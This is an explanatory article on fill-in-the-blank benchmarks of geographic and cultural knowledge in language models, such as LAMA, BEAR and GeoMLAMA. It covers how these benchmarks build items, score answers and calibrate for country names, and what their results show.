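# Template-based benchmarks of cultural and geographic knowledge in language models

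## Facts, language models and fill-in-the-blank tests

Template-based benchmarks of cultural and geographic knowledge test what a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, has learned about countries and their people. The tester writes a sentence with one gap for the country and another for the answer, fills in different countries, and checks which answer the model favours for each. *GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used the sentence "In traditional [X] weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually [MASK]", where [X] is the country and [MASK] is the word to predict. The model chooses from a list that includes red, white, yellow, black and blue. The correct answer is "red" for China and "white" for the United States.

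Suppose a model is asked what colour brides traditionally wear in China and answers "red". It may have learned this fact, or only that "red" often appears near the word "Chinese", whatever the text is about. Or it may answer "red" for every country, in which case it will also be right about India, where bridal wear is normally red too, and wrong about the United States. It gets the same mark for China in each case. Much of the research on these benchmarks is about how to tell which of these explanations lies behind a score.

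### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while rarer words and names are often split into several. One version of BERT, a model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, has a single token for Togo, while another splits it into "To" and "go" (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024). *BEAR*, the paper that gives this example, also reports that RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, splits 88% of 194 country names, so a test that accepts only one-token answers would exclude most of the world's countries for that model.

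Most models in use today are left-to-right models, which predict the next token from the earlier ones. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. Jurafsky and Martin note that GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral all work this way.

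The same calculation gives a probability for a whole sentence, because the probabilities of the successive tokens multiply:

p(The capital of France is Paris) = p(The) × p(capital | The) × p(of | The capital) × … × p(Paris | The capital of France is)

The vertical bar means "given". Since such products are tiny, researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The result is the sentence's log-likelihood, a negative number that is closer to zero for more probable sentences.

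A masked model, such as BERT, the best-known example, fills blanks using the words on both sides. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and the model has to restore the originals. Jurafsky and Martin trace the exercise to the cloze task, which Wilson Taylor described in 1953 and language teachers still set. Masked models generally do not write running text, and they are small by current standards. The original BERT has about 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion. Much of the early evidence about fill-in-the-blank tests comes from masked models, so applying it to current chatbots requires some care.

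The difference also affects how a test can work. In "The capital of [MASK] is Paris", a masked model can use the word "Paris", whereas a left-to-right model reaches the gap before it reads "Paris". One solution, which Wiland and colleagues use for both kinds of model, is to fill the gap with each possible answer and compare the scores of the finished sentences. In their worked example for Uganda, the sentence ending in "Kampala" has the highest log-likelihood, at −6.2, compared with −7.1 for "Bandar Seri Begawan", −8.4 for "Thimphu" and −9.8 for "Buenos Aires", so Kampala is taken as the model's answer. Masked models don't strictly assign a probability to a whole sentence, so for them Wiland and colleagues hide the tokens one at a time and add up the log-probabilities of restoring them. When they hide a token, they also hide any later tokens in the same word, because a visible "go" would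 make the hidden "To" of "Togo" too easy to guess.

### From a fact to a score

Many test items come from a knowledge base, a database of structured facts. The usual choice is Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's collaboratively edited database. A knowledge base stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris).

A template turns the triple into a sentence. For the capital relation, the template might be "The capital of [X] is [Y]". Putting France in the first slot and a blank in the second gives the cloze statement "The capital of France is [MASK]". The same template works for Uganda, Peru and every other country whose capital is in the database. When no database holds the facts, as with wedding dresses, people write the template and supply the answers for their own countries.

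The test is a probe, meaning that it measures what the trained model has already stored, without further training. Given the cloze statement, the model ranks possible answers by probability. If it ranks the whole vocabulary, it can fail by giving the wrong type of word. In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) found that for the template "[X] was born in [MASK]", the English BERT predicted cities and the multilingual version predicted years, both of which make good English sentences. A candidate list, a fixed set of answers from which the model must choose, prevents such errors. For the capital of France, it could consist of Paris, Kampala, Thimphu and Buenos Aires. However, a list also makes lucky guesses more likely, since a random pick from four candidates is right a quarter of the time.

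The gold answer is the one the benchmark counts as correct, here Paris. Some items have several. In the GeoMLAMA benchmark of Yin and colleagues, both "rice" and "bread" are gold answers for the staple food of Iran.

The commonest score is precision at one, or P@1:

P@1 = (items on which the top-ranked answer is a gold answer) ÷ (all items)

A model that ranks Paris first for France but Buenos Aires first for Uganda has a P@1 of 0.5 on those two items, even if it ranks Kampala a close second for Uganda. Researchers who want to give credit for near misses use P@k, which counts an item as correct if the gold answer is among the top k. Kassner and colleagues compute P@1 separately for each relation and then take the mean, so a relation with a thousand items has no more weight than one with fifty.

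These tests are popular partly because they take little work. A single template produces hundreds of items from an existing database, and nobody has to read and grade the answers. The tests are also easy to repeat, because the sentences and lists are fixed and the tester reads the probabilities directly instead of sampling text, which would add randomness. For cultural questions, the main attraction is that testers can compare countries. In GeoMLAMA, the candidate list for wedding dresses is the same for all five countries in the benchmark, and only the country's name changes.

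Even so, the comparison is not perfectly fair. Questions about some countries have more gold answers, so blind guessing succeeds more often on them. Comparing languages is also difficult. Kassner and colleagues could not translate every triple into every language, so each language had a different set of items. They therefore reported each result relative to the multilingual model's English score on the same triples.

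### Capitals, customs and borders

A country's capital is an encyclopedic fact. It concerns a particular named thing, has one agreed answer for most countries, and appears in general reference works. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, distinguish knowledge bases of such facts from commonsense ones, whose entries are ordinary phrases rather than identified people and places. Wikidata is an encyclopedic knowledge base, while ConceptNet, a public database that volunteers helped to write, is a commonsense one.

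What people in a country eat with is everyday cultural knowledge. Unlike the name of a capital, it is a generalisation about millions of people, which is why the templates contain words like "usually". It can be true despite exceptions and may have more than one good answer, and people seldom write it down about their own country. Yin and colleagues wanted this kind of knowledge and deliberately left out the names of presidents and festivals because, they said, such names involve tokens that are uncommon in some languages. Their answers are mostly plain words such as "rice" and "red". A high score on capitals therefore gives little reason to expect a high score on questions about cutlery, even though people might describe both tests as measuring knowledge of countries.

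Spatial knowledge concerns where things are in relation to one another, such as which countries share a border. Knowledge bases store it in the same form as other facts, for example (Germany, shares border with, Poland). But Germany has nine neighbours, so a test that accepts only one of them marks eight correct answers as wrong. According to Wiland and colleagues, LAMA, the early benchmark that most later ones build on, expects "Poland" and counts "Denmark" as an error. This conflicts with the LAMA paper, which describes removing the other valid answers before ranking, a step that should prevent such errors.

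A model can correctly fill in "Poland" as a country that borders Germany because texts often mention the two together, without having anything that resembles a map. A correct answer about one border does not show whether the model could put Germany, Poland and Belarus in order from west to east.

### Three routes to a right answer

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LAMA, defined a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object in a cloze statement expressing that fact. Petroni and colleagues warned that the best model in their study might not have done well "for the right reasons" and could have learned from the text which objects tend to occur with which subjects. Later work has made it useful to distinguish three ways a model can arrive at a correct answer.

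One possibility is that the model recalls the specific fact. It has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and the cloze statement prompts it to retrieve that fact.

Another is inference from a cue, most obviously a name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have inferred it from her Swedish-sounding name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares this to a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais was a native speaker of French, then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The wrong answer casts doubt on the correct one. BERT made the same kind of mistake. Of five French-speaking actors, it got only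 Marais right and assigned the others Italian, Albanian, Spanish and English.

The third route is a habitual answer, which the model gives whatever the subject is. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested for this by hiding both the subject and the answer from BERT, so that the model saw only that somebody was born somewhere. For more than half of the relations they tested, the overall pattern of answers was still strongly correlated with the pattern when the subject was visible. They call this process "guided guessing", in which the wording suggests a range of answers and the subject moderately influences the choice. Habitual answers can score well on an unbalanced test. Wiland and colleagues report that "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about which continent a place is on, because Wikidata includes so many small islands, so a model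 that always gave that answer would score 72%. A habit can also hide knowledge. Yin and colleagues point out that a model might choose "knives" over "chopsticks" for China just because "knives" is more frequent in its training text.

Saynova and colleagues classify answers differently. They group name-based inference and habitual answers under "heuristics", and reserve "guesswork" for answers in which the model has little confidence. They count an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five differently worded versions of the question. They also re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, that earlier studies had treated as recall, and judged that 510 probably relied on heuristics. For 365, the subject was so little known that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. These estimates rely on indirect signs, such as how many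 people visit a Wikipedia page, but they are large enough to make it unsafe to equate a correct answer with recall.

Whether that matters depends on what one expects of "knowledge". Safavi and Koutra observe that studies have reached different conclusions partly because they use different standards for what a model should know. Someone who only wants the right capital may not care how the model found it. But cues and habits fail where the facts depart from the usual pattern, as they do for Ceccaldi. Those cases are important for a cultural benchmark because questions about a particular country are largely meant to test whether the model can tell it apart from others.

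Cues to the answer are also harder to remove from cultural questions than from questions about people. A researcher can discard items in which a person's name gives the answer away, but the wedding question makes no sense without "Chinese", which is both its subject and a possible cue. If the model predicts "white" for the United States, it isn't just predicting "red" for every country. It may still have learned only that "red" is more likely after the word "Chinese", and nothing about Chinese brides. A better check would be another question about China whose answer is a different colour, such as the traditional colour of mourning clothes, which is white. If the model predicts "red" there too, its answer about weddings probably reflects only an association between the two words.

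## Building a probe from a knowledge base

Most later fill-in-the-blank tests of knowledge follow the pattern of LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues released in 2019. LAMA covers geographical facts, such as capitals, official languages, continents and borders, and some general common sense. Researchers have since spent years correcting its faults. Their corrections also matter for cultural benchmarks, because whether a model passes a question can depend on how the tester scores the answer.

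### What LAMA contains

LAMA combines four sources. The largest, T-REx, contains Wikidata triples that other researchers had automatically matched to Wikipedia sentences stating the same facts. Petroni and colleagues took 41 relations from it, with at most 1,000 facts each, and wrote one template by hand for each relation. Most later studies use only this part of LAMA. A second source, Google-RE, contains facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. LAMA keeps three of its relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death.

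Petroni and colleagues didn't use templates in the same way for the other two sources. For ConceptNet, they looked for a sentence that contained both the subject and the object, such as "Birds have feathers", and hid the object. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they rewrote 305 questions as statements, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ____".

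Every answer in LAMA is a single token. Predicting longer answers requires choosing extra settings, such as how to adjust for length, and Petroni and colleagues thought these would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They also restricted all the models to a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. BERT's full vocabulary has roughly 30,000 tokens, while that of ELMo, an older model in the study, has 800,000, so ELMo would otherwise have had the harder task.

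The model ranks all 21,000 tokens for each blank. In one published example, "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with [MASK]", the gold answer is "Uganda". BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models in the study, ranked India first with a log-probability of −3.0 (about 5%) and Uganda second with −3.2 (about 4%). India also has diplomatic relations with Kenya, but LAMA removes other correct answers only if they are in its data, so BERT gets the point only if the data list India.

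### How BERT compared with simpler systems

Petroni and colleagues compared the language models with three other systems. The first always gives the most frequent answers for the relation in the test data, so its score is the highest possible for a system that gives the same answers for every subject. The second is a trained relation extractor, which builds a small database from the Wikipedia sentences containing the facts. The third, DrQA, searches Wikipedia for an answer. The table gives P@1 as a percentage.

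| Source | Facts | Relations | Most frequent answers | Trained system | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 34,039 | 41 | 22.0 | 33.8 (extractor) | 32.3 |
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | 4.4 | 7.6 (extractor) | 10.5 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 37.5 (DrQA) | 17.4 |

BERT-large roughly matched the extractor on T-REx, even though the extractor was given the relevant sentences and generous help with matching names. This result drew attention to the idea that language models store facts. On SQuAD, BERT was well behind DrQA at P@1 but much closer when the top ten answers counted, scoring 57.1% to DrQA's 63.5%.

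The most frequent answers are the more useful baseline here, because they reach two-thirds of BERT's score on T-REx without using the subject. The gap between the two scores varies a lot by relation. On one-to-one relations, such as capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%, so BERT must have been using the name of the country or city. On many-to-many relations, such as shared borders, BERT-large scored 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%. BERT had no access to the test answers and may have been right about different items, but a score so close to the baseline is weak evidence that it had learned which countries are neighbours.

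### Is a score a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues regard a LAMA score as a lower bound on a model's knowledge. They found that a different wording sometimes worked better, so a wrong answer could come from the template's wording. They compare this to a database that stores employment under "works-for", where a search for "is-working-for" would find nothing although the facts are there.

There is good evidence that templates can understate what a model knows. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) put ten completed statements of the same relation before each question, and BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.5% to 44.8%. One of their examples is Rodmarton, an English village. When BERT-large had to complete "Rodmarton is a", its top answer was "farmer", with a probability of 3.9%. When the sentence "Nantmor is a village" came first, it gave "village"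 a probability of 75.5%. The model may have copied the word, but copying can't explain why an example about an airport also moved "village" up to second place, behind "town". The gains were largest for vague relations such as "is a" and smallest for clear ones such as capitals, so the original templates probably understated knowledge of capitals less than other knowledge.

Some improvements of this kind are not evidence of hidden knowledge. When Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) added a Wikipedia paragraph to each question in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, BERT-large's T-REx score rose by a similar amount, from 32.3% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from questions where the paragraph contained the answer, so BERT was reading the fact rather than recalling it.

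Calling a LAMA score a "lower bound" also assumes that every correct answer reflects knowledge. On Google-RE, the examples that Adolphs and colleagues added lowered BERT-large's score from 10.5% to 7.0%. They suspect that BERT had been inferring birthplaces from people's names and that the examples disrupted these guesses. If so, part of the original 10.5% didn't reflect knowledge of the people concerned. Poor wording can therefore make a LAMA score too low, but good guesses can also make it too high, and which error is larger can't be determined from the score alone.

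### Typed querying and longer answers

LAMA's scoring rule, which Kassner and colleagues call untyped querying, takes the most probable word in the whole vocabulary:

answer = the word w in V with the highest p(w | t)

Here V is the vocabulary and t is the sentence with its blank. Kassner and colleagues object that this rule allows the answers of the wrong type mentioned earlier and penalises answers that don't fit the grammar. French, for example, uses different words for "in" before different countries ("à Chypre", "au Mexique", "en Inde"), so a single template can suit only some of them. Better wording did not solve the problem. When a native speaker corrected and paraphrased the German templates, the untyped score rose only from 18.1% to 20.9%.

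Their solution, typed querying, restricts the choice to a candidate list C:

answer = the candidate c in C with the highest p(c | t)

The list contains every object in the dataset for that relation, so a question about a capital has all the other capitals as options.

They also dropped the single-token rule, which had excluded many facts. The share excluded varies by model and by study. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues had to remove about 15% of LAMA to test RoBERTa, while Wiland and colleagues found that the rule excluded an average of 63% of facts per relation for the smaller RoBERTa, and 90% for capitals. Part of the difference may come from how RoBERTa handles spaces, because it can keep a name as one token after a space but split it at the start of a text.

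For an answer e with l tokens, Kassner and colleagues put l blanks in the sentence and average the log-probabilities of the tokens:

score(e) = [log p(e₁ | t) + log p(e₂ | t) + … + log p(eₗ | t)] ÷ l

On multi-token answers, multilingual BERT's mean P@1 across languages was 0.03 with untyped querying and 0.17 with typed querying. Some of that gain probably comes from the shorter list, which makes lucky guesses more likely, but the untyped score was so low that it was a poor measure of knowledge anyway.

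### Scoring the whole statement

Typed querying still needs a blank, which suits masked models better than left-to-right ones. BEAR, the 2024 benchmark by Wiland and colleagues, has no blank. It inserts each candidate in the template and picks the finished statement with the highest log-likelihood, as in the Uganda example above. The justification is a short piece of algebra:

log p(a | t) = log p(a, t) − log p(t)

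Here, a is the candidate and t is the rest of the statement. The last term doesn't affect the ranking because t is the same for every candidate, so comparing whole statements is equivalent to comparing answers. For masked models, Wiland and colleagues use the token-by-token substitute described earlier.

BEAR scores each answer by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens instead of averaging them. In its example, BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". After the first two pieces, the last is almost certain, so its log-probability is close to zero and raises the average. Averaging could therefore rank "souvenir" above "gift", a single token, even if "gift" were the more probable word. Adding instead favours short and common answers, because each extra token can only lower the total. Even so, sums gave higher accuracy than averages in BEAR's tests, and *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*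 (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) found the same with newer models.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose a masked model has to name the capital of Mongolia and splits "Ulaanbaatar" into three tokens. The second-to-last column shows how easily the model restores the other words, especially "Mongolia", when the candidate is visible, and the last column gives the total for the whole statement.

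| Candidate | Log-probabilities of its tokens | Average | Sum | Rest of sentence | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulaanbaatar | −3.9, −1.2, −0.6 | −1.9 | −5.7 | −2.1 | −7.8 |
| Beijing | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −6.4 | −8.6 |
| Moscow | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −6.0 | −9.5 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −6.9, −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 | −1.6 | −8.0 | −6.5 | −14.5 |

(In practice the token values would differ slightly between rules, because Kassner and colleagues hide all the tokens of an answer at once.)

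With untyped querying, the model might wrongly rank "unknown" first, at −1.5. LAMA would exclude the question because the answer is too long. Typed querying with averages gives the right answer, Ulaanbaatar, if the list contains only the first three cities. If the list also contains Bandar Seri Begawan, the capital of Brunei, the model chooses that instead, because most of its tokens have values close to zero. Adding up the values of the answer's tokens gives Beijing. Adding up the values for the whole statement gives Ulaanbaatar again, because "Beijing" makes the model assign a higher probability to "China" than to "Mongolia" in the sentence.

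A left-to-right model would not get this last benefit. It scores each word using only the words before it, so "The capital of Mongolia is" gets the same score whichever candidate follows. When the answer comes last, the whole-statement rule reduces to summing the scores of the answer's tokens (plus the full stop), and with the numbers above Beijing would rank first. Wiland and colleagues found that masked models were significantly less accurate when only the answer's tokens counted.

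BEAR found that masked models did slightly better than causal models of equal size. RoBERTa-large scored 21.5% and GPT-2 medium 19.0%, with 355 million parameters each. Wiland and colleagues suggest that masked training may be better at capturing facts. But the scoring rule may also contribute, because it lets a masked model use the link between "Mongolia" and "Ulaanbaatar" in both directions, and that link may be only an association between two names.

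Larger differences are easier to interpret. Within each family of models, accuracy rose with size, for example from 13.5% for the smallest GPT-2 to 26.2% for the largest. Across all 22 models, scores ranged from 11.4% for the smaller XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model, to 66.9% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Random guessing would give 4.7%. As a check, Wiland and colleagues also tested two versions of BioGPT, which has the same design as GPT-2 but was trained only on biomedical abstracts. They scored 10.8% and 13.6%, well below comparable GPT-2 models, as expected if BEAR measures general knowledge. Both scores were still two to three times the chance level. Biomedical abstracts do mention countries and universities, but some of the correct answers may be educated guesses.

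### The choice of wrong options

The chance level of a benchmark is the average of 1/k over its items, where k is the number of candidate answers for an item. BEAR's lists have between 5 and 60 candidates, with an average of 31.7 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). A larger version of BEAR, with 40,916 items and longer lists, has a chance level of 2.5%. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores only 42.0% on this version, which is harder because of both its longer lists and its less familiar subjects.

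Kissling and colleagues isolated the effect of the list by drawing shorter lists from BEAR's one-to-one relations, which normally have 60 options. Accuracy fell as they added options. With five, GPT-2 large was right 49% of the time, compared with the 20% that Wiland and colleagues had reported for it with all 60. Chance explains only part of the difference. A common correction subtracts the chance level and divides by the maximum possible gain over chance:

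corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

This gives 0.36 with five options and 0.19 with 60. A longer list is more likely to contain a wrong option that the model is likely to choose, and the correction doesn't account for this. Benchmarks with different lists are therefore hard to compare even after correcting for chance.

The contents of the list matter as much as its length. Wrong options are normally the same type as the right one, so a question about a birthplace offers only places. *Multilingual LAMA* uses every object of the relation, while *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) randomly samples up to 50 to save computing time. The 2025 paper follows Khodja and colleagues in counting a fact as known if the model gives the true statement a higher probability than versions with a different object, so whether a fact counts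 as known depends on which false versions the tester included.

Nearby countries are good wrong options because they expose models that have learned only the approximate region. In one of BEAR's published errors, Llama 2 gave Pakistan a 68% share among the candidates for Zahir Khan's birthplace and gave Afghanistan, the gold answer, 27%. Without Pakistan on the list, the model would have been right. Similarly, "white" is a better wrong option than "purple" for the color of a wedding dress in China, since white wedding dresses are common elsewhere.

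BEAR also makes each answer within a relation correct equally often, so a model that always gives the same answer scores no better than chance. Wiland and colleagues removed subjects whose names give the answer away, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its manufacturer, but they could not remove every cue. For example, Llama 2 gave Turkey as the place of death of Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist who died in Sweden. Turkey was a sensible guess, and guessing in the same way would give the right answer for most people who die in their own country.

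BEAR also leaves out many-to-many relations, including shared borders, to avoid questions with several correct answers. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) describes LM-KBC, a benchmark that instead prompts models for all the correct answers and accepts alternative names. That approach seems better suited to borders, and to customs for which a country has more than one usual answer.

### Uses since 2025

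Researchers still use LAMA's data and BEAR, mostly to study how models learn and store facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) used BEAR to measure how efficiently models learn facts from their training text. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues used it to test influence functions, a method for estimating which training examples are responsible for a model's output. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a given fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and used BEAR's items to check whether the fact had disappeared. Such studies need many simple facts, each with one answer and a fixed set of alternatives.

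Other papers use the probe as a preliminary step. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used T-REx to examine the internals of models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and kept only facts that each model "demonstrably knows". A fact qualified if the first token of the gold answer was among the model's top three predictions. This standard is lenient because a guess based on a name could meet it.

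Kissling and colleagues applied BEAR to recent open models to test whether their confidence is justified. Answers that a model gives a probability of 0.8 among the candidates should be right 80% of the time. Most models were overconfident, and the masked ones were much worse. Confidence differed from accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average for the smaller BERT, and by about 9 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A high probability in a probe therefore does not by itself show that the model knows the fact.

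Their accuracy figures also show that BEAR is not yet too easy for small current models. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 51.0% and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 53.9%, both below the 62.4% of the original 7-billion-parameter Gemma. The newer models may not know less, because they were trained to follow instructions and the original Gemma was not. That training prepares models to answer questions, while BEAR scores them by the probability they assign to bare statements.

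These studies mostly leave out the leading commercial models. BEAR needs the probability of every token in a given sentence, which companies generally don't provide for their chatbots. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their small model with GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions that models answer in text. *Beyond Questions* (2026) instead prompts a model to write everything it knows about a subject and then checks the statements, because a benchmark with fixed questions can't detect knowledge outside its scope. But the model's output may omit the topics a tester wants to compare, so comparing its knowledge of bridal wear in China and in the United States still requires asking about both.

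## GeoMLAMA: construction, scoring and results

GeoMLAMA (Geo-Diverse Commonsense Multilingual Language Models Analysis) tests language models on the same questions about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, such as what time of day people shower or whether households employ servants. Each question appears in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili, each a major language of one of the five countries. Yin and colleagues had to get the answers from people because Wikidata, the source of most facts in LAMA and BEAR, does not generally record such information.

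### From 16 concepts to 3,125 prompts

Yin and colleagues began by choosing 16 concepts that exist everywhere but take different forms in different countries. Every country has weddings, traffic and units of measurement, but brides wear different colours, drivers sit on different sides of the car, and people measure length in feet or in metres. The same question can therefore be asked about all five countries, but the benchmark leaves out anything unique to one of them, such as Thanksgiving dinner.

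GeoMLAMA has 25 English templates, each with a slot for the country. Some concepts need more than one template. Stock prices, for example, have one for the colour that shows a rise and another for the colour that shows a fall.

In the third stage, people from each country supplied the gold answers. The table gives some examples.

| Question | United States | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
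| Colour of the bride's outfit | white | red | red | white | white |
| Colour of clothes at a traditional funeral | black | white | white | black | black |
| Colour that shows a rising stock price | green | red | green | green | green |
| Are household servants rare or common? | rare | rare | common | rare | rare |
| Climate zone | temperate | temperate | tropical | temperate | tropical |
| Main transport in big cities 30 years ago | car | bicycle | bus, train | car | bus, car |

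Yin and colleagues checked the answers with a survey that drew 33 responses, an average of fewer than seven per country. A survey this small can catch plain mistakes, such as putting the driver on the wrong side of the car, but it can't settle questions on which a country is divided. For example, if 60% of people in a country shower in the evening and 40% in the morning, and seven of them report their own habit, there is a 29% chance that most will say "morning".

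Finally, Yin and colleagues translated the templates and added four paraphrases of each, so every question has five wordings in every language. This gives the total number of prompts:

5 languages × 5 countries × 25 templates × 5 wordings = 3,125

The benchmark contains 25 facts about each country, or 125 in all, and tests each one with 25 prompts.

### How GeoMLAMA scores an answer

The candidate lists vary in length. For example, the colour questions offer eight colours, but the question about servants offers only "rare" and "common". Each candidate e gets a score l(e), the average log-probability of its tokens given the prompt t, as in the typed querying of Kassner and colleagues. The prompt includes the country's name.

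GeoMLAMA adds a step that LAMA and BEAR do not have. To stop common words such as "knives" from beating "chopsticks" for China, Yin and colleagues score each candidate again with the country left out. The wedding prompt becomes "In traditional weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually [MASK]", and the candidate's score on this prompt is l′. Calibration subtracts one from the other:

s(e) = l(e) − l′(e)

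The model's answer is the candidate with the highest s. Since subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, s measures how much the country's name raises a candidate's probability. A value of 0 means the name makes no difference, and for a one-token answer, a value of 0.7 means it doubles the probability.

Calibration also reduces the problem, described earlier, that averaging can give long words high scores because their later tokens are easy to predict. If a model splits "chopsticks" into "chop" and "sticks", the second token is almost certain whether or not the prompt mentions China. It contributes about the same amount to l and l′, so most of its effect cancels out.

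The last step is to turn the ranking into an accuracy figure. GeoMLAMA looks at as many of the model's top candidates as the question has gold answers. For the staple food of Iran, which has two ("rice" and "bread"), the model's top two candidates count. If they include rice but not bread, the model has found one of the two. The score for a set of prompts is:

accuracy = (gold answers found) ÷ (all gold answers)

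This measure equals P@1 when a question has one gold answer. The two differ for Iran's staple food, where rice and bread are both gold answers, because a model that ranked rice first and bread last would still get a perfect P@1 score.

The chance of guessing correctly varies a lot between questions. If a question has n gold answers and k candidates, a random ranking finds each gold answer with probability n/k. This probability is 12.5% for the colour of a wedding dress, 50% for servants and 25% for transport in Kenya, where two of eight options are correct. The average over the benchmark is about 25%.

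### When calibration helps and when it hurts

In the following invented example, calibration corrects a wrong answer in one case and changes a right answer to a wrong one in another.

| Question | Candidate | l (country named) | l′ (no country) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people in China eat with | chopsticks | −2.6 | −4.9 | +2.3 |
| What people in China eat with | knives | −2.1 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
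| What people in China eat with | spoons | −2.8 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Wedding dress in the United States | white | −0.7 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Wedding dress in the United States | red | −2.5 | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| Wedding dress in the United States | blue | −3.2 | −4.0 | +0.8 |

In the question about China, the model gives "knives" a probability of 12% and "chopsticks" 7%, so its uncalibrated answer is wrong. But "knives" was already likely when the prompt didn't mention China, while adding China raised "chopsticks" from 0.7% to 7%. The calibrated answer is therefore "chopsticks", and it seems fair to credit the model with knowing the fact.

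In the question about the United States, the model gives "white", the right answer, a probability of 50% and "blue" 4%. But "white" was also its answer when the prompt named no country, so adding "American" could not raise that probability much. The probability of "blue" roughly doubled from a very low level, perhaps because "American" and "blue" often occur together in descriptions of the flag. After calibration, "blue" therefore ranks first and the model's answer is scored as wrong.

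Bayes' rule gives a more general explanation of this error. If the prompt without a country works as an average over countries, then for a one-token answer:

s(e) = log p(e | country, t) − log p(e | t) = log p(country | e, t) − log p(country | t)

On the right-hand side, t stands for the template without the country. The last term is the same for every candidate, so s ranks candidates by how strongly each one suggests the country. In effect, calibration replaces the question "What colour do American brides usually wear?" with "Which colour of wedding dress most suggests America?". The two questions have the same answer for chopsticks and China, but different answers when a country does what most other countries do.

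Suppose the only two candidates are "rare" and "common", and a model gives "rare" a probability of 80% when asked about servants without a country and 75% when asked about Kenya. "Rare" is the gold answer and still the more probable one for Kenya. But naming Kenya raises the probability of "common" from 20% to 25%, so the calibrated answer is "common". With two candidates, the calibrated answer is always the one whose probability rises when the country is named, however much more probable the other is.

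This makes calibrated scores harder to compare between countries, because the rule favors countries whose customs differ from the default, regardless of what the model knows about them. On the question about rising stock prices, the answer for four of the five countries is "green", which is also a likely default, so calibration helps a model for China and may hurt it for the other four. On the question about servants, calibration helps for India and may hurt elsewhere.

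Calibration removes credit for habitual answers, as intended, but it leaves the association between "Chinese" and "red" discussed earlier, which would give "red" a high s even in a model that knew nothing about weddings. GeoMLAMA's question about funerals could help identify such a model, but the accuracy figure for China combines all 25 questions, so it does not show whether the model answered both the wedding and funeral questions correctly.

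### The reported results

Yin and colleagues tested 11 multilingual models from the mBERT, XLM, mT5 and XGLM families. The mBERT and XLM models are masked, and the XGLM models are left-to-right. The mT5 models read a sentence with a gap and write the missing text.

Most scores were between 30% and 40%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones of the same family, whereas in BEAR accuracy rose steadily with size.

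More surprisingly, a country's own language (Persian for Iran, for example) was rarely the best one for questions about that country, and some languages gave better results for a foreign country than for their own. Yin and colleagues suggest the reason is reporting bias, meaning that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. They support this with word counts from Wikipedia.

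The GeoMLAMA paper also concluded that the models were not intrinsically biased towards knowledge about the United States. Many people had expected such a bias because much of the text on the internet is in English and about America.

The appendix also reports results for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, far more than any of the 11 models. Its scores on English prompts averaged about 60% across the five countries, well above the usual range for the multilingual models. (The paper prints this average as 50.23, but the five figures in the row average about 60.3, so the printed number is probably an error.) This result casts doubt on the claim that size has little effect on this kind of knowledge. Size may matter only over a wider range than the 11 models covered. But GPT-3, unlike those models, was trained on overwhelmingly English text, so size may not be the reason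 for its lead.

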